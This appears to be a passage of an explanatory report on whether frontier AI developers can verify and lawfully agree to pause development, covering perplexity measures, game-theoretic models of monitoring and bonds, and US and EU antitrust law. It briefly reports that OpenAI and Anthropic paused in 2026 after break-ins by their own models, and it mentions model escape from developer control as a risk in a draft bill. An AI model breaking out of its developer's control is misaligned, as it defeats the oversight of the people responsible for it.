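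Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly up to GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model after it. The scores cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's models became much more capable while the scores were flat because the company improved later training and taught them to reason step by step. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

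The scores also do not show that AI was speeding up its own development. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. A change in how the models divide text into tokens may also have affected the scores.

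Comparing companies is harder. Microsoft reported 0.819 for one of its models, a figure that is directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test and divides text the same way. Other developers would need a common test and a measure that doesn't depend on how they divide text. Anthropic had published no such figures at the time. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may have prevented it, because the quiet period after Anthropic's share listing ran until 14 December. He also notes that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival therefore has little basis for treating that call as a promise.

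If developers agreed on a limit, secure hardware could run a secret common test and report only whether a model had crossed the limit. But the limit would give developers, who usually want to score well on tests, a reason to score badly. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model and hiding a better one, so inspectors would still have to account for the developer's chips to rule that out.

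### Why a verified limit wears out

A limit that inspectors can check may still not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause work on improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has relied heavily on copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. If it resumes later, it has more chips and catches up sooner. The leader therefore has less time to discover a breach and restart as the pause goes on, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

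In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from the pause before paying for monitoring, and 1 from a race. A cheat gets 3.2 if it succeeds but only 1 if the other side finds out in time. A 32% chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter it. As the time to catch up shrinks, achieving that 32% requires more monitoring:

| Months since the pause began | Months needed to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Left from the pause |
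|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than either country gains from avoiding the race, so they can no longer sustain the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the pause lasts only until month 10.9.

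The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence of their true size and took the length of the race and the follower's lag from a scenario. The example also assumes that catching up is valuable in itself, although in the underlying simulation the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. A 32% chance of discovery may deter a country from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

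Leading developers may have even less time than Gan's countries if they are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible.

Developers could make the pause last longer by limiting the growth of their computing power as well as its use. They could also post bonds. In the main example, if a developer caught cheating in time also forfeited a bond of 1, a 22% chance of discovery would deter cheating, and the pause could last until about month 31 instead of month 18.9.

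## Legal analysis: what competitors may promise each other

Developers might break the law by agreeing to a limit, even one they could verify. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's closing statement, in which Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

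Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Its statement is a forecast of what it would do, so rivals could hardly accuse it of breaking its word if it carried on. But the statement is still worded as a conditional commitment, which would create legal problems if a rival accepted it.

### Agreements to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust (competition) law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them. Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule, and a pause is in form an agreement between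 competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

A court might still consider the developers' reasons for a pause. Felstead takes the rule on output from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se, but it applied the rule of reason in this case because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. It still struck down the limit on televised games. A court might also apply the rule of reason to the developers' pause if it were part of a larger joint project. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research would be much easier to defend in court, but it doesn't include an agreement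 to slow down.

Even under the rule of reason, courts may reject safety as a justification for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the Court would not let an industry defend a restraint by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

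Developers could instead argue that a short pause might increase what the industry supplies in the long run, because a disaster that led governments to shut down much of the industry would leave customers with fewer products and suppliers. The rule of reason allows claims about output, but this one would need evidence of how likely the disaster is, and Anthropic's own tests for biological risk had not settled whether the danger was high or low. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards pauses triggered by tests, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything from the developers, but this argument is untested.

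A company's lawyers also have to consider the consequences of losing an antitrust case. Customers who win one collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. Suppose that joining a pause gives each developer a 25% chance of losing a case, which would lower its payoff by 10. The expected loss of 2.5 exceeds the 2 that each gains in the earlier prisoner's dilemma by moving from a race to mutual restraint, so both would rather race even if each trusted the other completely.

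### Legal risk rises with commitment

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Developers or auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and stop developing similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for safeguards.
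5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions:

| Version | What a rival can rely on | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure on the others | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Contracts with an outsider | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
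| Developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | Duties that each owes the others | High, because a court may apply the per se rule |

The separate contracts protect developers less than they might hope. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor went along knowing that the plan called for joint action. Developers that signed identical contracts with one auditor would also know that the plan called for joint action.

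Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause work also help prove that an agreement exists. A duty to notify rivals of a failed test shows that the companies communicated about what they would produce. An inspection clause has to define the limit, and a penalty shows that each company accepted an obligation. A cautious lawyer would therefore strike out most of the terms that would make a rival believe the promise.

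### When public statements become evidence

Four subscribers to AI services are already trying to prove an agreement from public statements alone. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they sued the four companies (SpaceXAI was formerly xAI) in a federal court in California on 18 September. They say that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that the coordination began to take shape with the employees' statement in July. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

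The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that decides by itself to slow down. Their case is harder to make because the executives endorsed an aim without agreeing on a limit, a starting date or a duration. The disclaimer in Anthropic's prospectus made the company's call for a slowdown less credible to rivals, but it may help the company in court.

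If developers slowed down at about the same time, this could also count against them. Competitors may watch and react to each other as long as they decide independently. In November 2026 a judge in the same federal district refused to dismiss a suit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting the supply of memory chips. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* reports her view that the allegations went beyond rivals watching each other like hawks and resembled "hawks flying in formation". In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against the same companies over an earlier supply restriction.

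The chip ruling only lets the case proceed, but it suggests that developers should be able to show a separate reason for each pause. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily do so for their pauses in the summer of 2026, because each was dealing with break-ins by its own models. A pause that began because a rival had paused would be harder to explain, although it is the kind that would show that rivals could rely on each other.

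### Would a court enforce a bond?

A developer that broke an unlawful agreement could probably refuse to pay the damages it had promised. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), a steel company had promised to pay into miners' benefit funds for coal it bought from producers that did not contribute to them. It bought the coal and didn't pay. When the funds sued, the Supreme Court held that the company could defend itself by arguing that its promise was illegal under antitrust and labour law. A damages clause between developers would work similarly, since it would require a company to pay for doing what the agreement discouraged. A developer that raced could argue that the pause had been illegal, and the hostage would lose its value when the injured rival tried to collect it.

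Money already in escrow is somewhat safer, because a developer that broke the agreement would have to sue to get it back, and courts often refuse to help either party to an illegal bargain. But the escrow agent might fear being sued and hold the money until a judge told it what to do.

Even if an agreement is lawful, contract law may prevent a court from enforcing the bond. American courts enforce a damages clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty, and they treat bonds similarly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that holds back while its rival races loses 3. If inspectors catch only 25% of breaches, the bond has to be 8 to deter cheating, and a judge could see that as a penalty. A bond of 3 would deter cheating only if inspectors caught at least two-thirds of breaches. Courts are more flexible when losses are hard to estimate, as they would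 be here, but a lower chance of detection requires a larger bond, which is harder to defend as an estimate of the loss.

Developers could avoid the penalty rule by promising to pay each other for holding back, as volunteers did in an experiment described earlier. Antitrust lawyers would probably object to this even more, because each company would be paying a competitor not to produce.

A bond that a developer posts alone carries less antitrust risk. The developer could publish its own limit and arrange for a bank to give the deposit to charity if an auditor found a breach. It could also arrange to get the deposit back as soon as a named rival crossed the same limit. This would make the commitment conditional on the rival's conduct without an agreement between competitors. But if several developers discussed their bonds and then posted matching ones, plaintiffs could argue that the bonds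 carried out an agreement.

### What existing law already allows

Many antitrust specialists think the developers have exaggerated the antitrust problem. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) argues that companies can do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

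Current and former officials have said much the same. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the division in September, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told companies they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement covered warning signs and defences, but not prices, output or business plans.

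The two sides are mostly talking about different agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several kinds of cooperation, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power for safety research and pausing. The 2014 statement is a good precedent for accident reports and warnings about flaws in a model, but a poor one for an agreement on release dates or the size of training runs. Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, so he was not defending a joint pause.

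Embedded evaluators carry less antitrust risk because, as Holland & Knight observes, a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone. They could also report publicly whether a developer had followed its own published policy. If they instead reported to rivals so that each could police a shared limit, their reports might look more like the Sugar Institute's information exchange. The permitted forms of cooperation can therefore help a developer learn what its rivals are doing, but don't let developers bind each other to do less.

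### Ways to make a pause lawful

Companies, officials and scholars have suggested several ways to avoid the problem. These proposals differ in whether they would cover an agreement to limit the pace of AI development and in who could still sue.

| Route | Would it cover a limit on pace? | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Only if the agencies chose to include one | Customers and states |
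| Review letter from the Justice Department | Only the plan that the companies described | Customers and states, and the department if it changed its mind |
| Standards body | Doubtful | The government, customers and states |
| Exemption passed by Congress | If the law said so | Anyone the law did not stop |
| Law that imposes the limit | Yes | Probably nobody, if companies only obeyed the law |

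The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and sought public comment on a replacement in February 2026. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that comments closed in May and that one research group had proposed a 25% market-share threshold for joint research. The leading AI developers' combined share would probably exceed that. New guidance could, as Felstead proposes, state when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. It would not bind customers or states, though a judge might find it persuasive.

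A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter stating whether the department would challenge it. According to ProMarket, a competition policy publication, most such requests concern joint ventures or sharing business information. A letter suits a pause better than general guidance does, because officials can examine the pause's trigger, end date and the auditor's role. Applying would also require the developers to write down the limit they have in mind, which would give each of them more information than another essay would.

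*AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the views of antitrust experts it consulted. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably forbids it and agencies might go on to weigh other social goals too. The Chamber doesn't say how many experts answered, so the survey is useful for its arguments but can't show how common each view is.

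**Standards bodies.** One of the Chamber's experts thought that a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety standards against competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be legally safer if it defined tests that any developer could use and left release dates to each company, though a company that helps to write a test can still favour its own models.

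Developers could also form a joint research venture. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are not liable for triple damages. Holland & Knight describes the Act's protection as only partial. The Act generally doesn't protect companies that agree to restrict their own separate research, which a pause would require.

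Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let developers negotiate a limit, but they could still be sued for adopting it. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Agencies can decide not to sue, but only Congress can stop customers from suing. A clear exemption would also prevent developers from using antitrust law as a defence against paying a bond, although the rule on penalties would still apply unless Congress changed it too.

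The main objection to an exemption is that the companies would use it to protect themselves from competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Congress could reduce this danger by exempting only fixed-term pauses that are triggered by an independent body and involve no discussion of prices. Felstead, who wants safety cooperation to be easier, also opposes a general exemption.

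Felstead considers a law that sets the limit the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours.

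The bill would let a judge stop one dangerous model but would not set a common pace. If every model stayed below those thresholds while the race got faster, developers that wanted to slow down would still need an agreement and would face the same legal risk as before. Amodei's later proposal for statutory speed limits would address this more directly.

### The European Union

European law is stricter in some ways and more flexible in others. Article 101 of the EU treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits, and makes prohibited agreements void. A bond in such an agreement would therefore be at least as hard to enforce as in the United States. Regulators also don't need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports an official's view, about pricing software, that concerted conduct or an exchange of information is enough.

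But Article 101 also allows restrictions that bring enough technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave some competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. AI developers could defend a pause on similar public-interest grounds, but it would stop the newest products instead of the worst. The Commission favours joint research partly because it can bring new products to market sooner, according to a passage Felstead quotes in his longer paper. In September 2026, the EU's competition chief suggested that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

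### Washington in December 2026

By early December neither the Justice Department nor the FTC had announced guidance on AI safety cooperation, although Woodward had said in September that his department was considering it. The Antitrust Division's previous head had left in February. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) records that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to replace her.

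The subscribers' lawsuit was still at an early stage. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement.

Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No exemption was known to have become law by early December. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal separately sought a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

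The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but that it was still unclear what any legislation would look like. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Those officials could bring antitrust cases whatever the federal agencies decided about a pause.
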